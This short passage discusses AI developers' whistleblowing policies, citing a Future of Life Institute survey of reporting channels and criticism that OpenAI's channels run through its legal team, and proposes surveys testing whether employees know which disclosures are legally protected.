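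The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing policies* (2025) asked AI developers which reporting channels they offered. The answers included managers, human resources, legal departments and direct disclosure to a public authority. The survey also asked whether former employees and contractors had fewer channels, fewer reportable subjects or weaker protection from retaliation. This is useful for comparing policies, but it doesn't show whether staff trust the channels.

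Employees have reasons to distrust internal reporting channels. OpenAI has had an anonymous "integrity hotline" since at least 2024. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* points out that the company's whistleblower channels run through its legal team, which would also have to defend the company if the employee later sued. It adds that OpenAI's policy gives little detail about how the company would protect people who use these channels.

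A good survey would check what employees know as well as ask how they feel. It could describe a worrying test result and ask whether the respondent could safely take it to her manager, the Attorney General, METR or a journalist. An employee who wrongly believed the law protected a conversation with METR would be in more danger than one who knew she was unsure.
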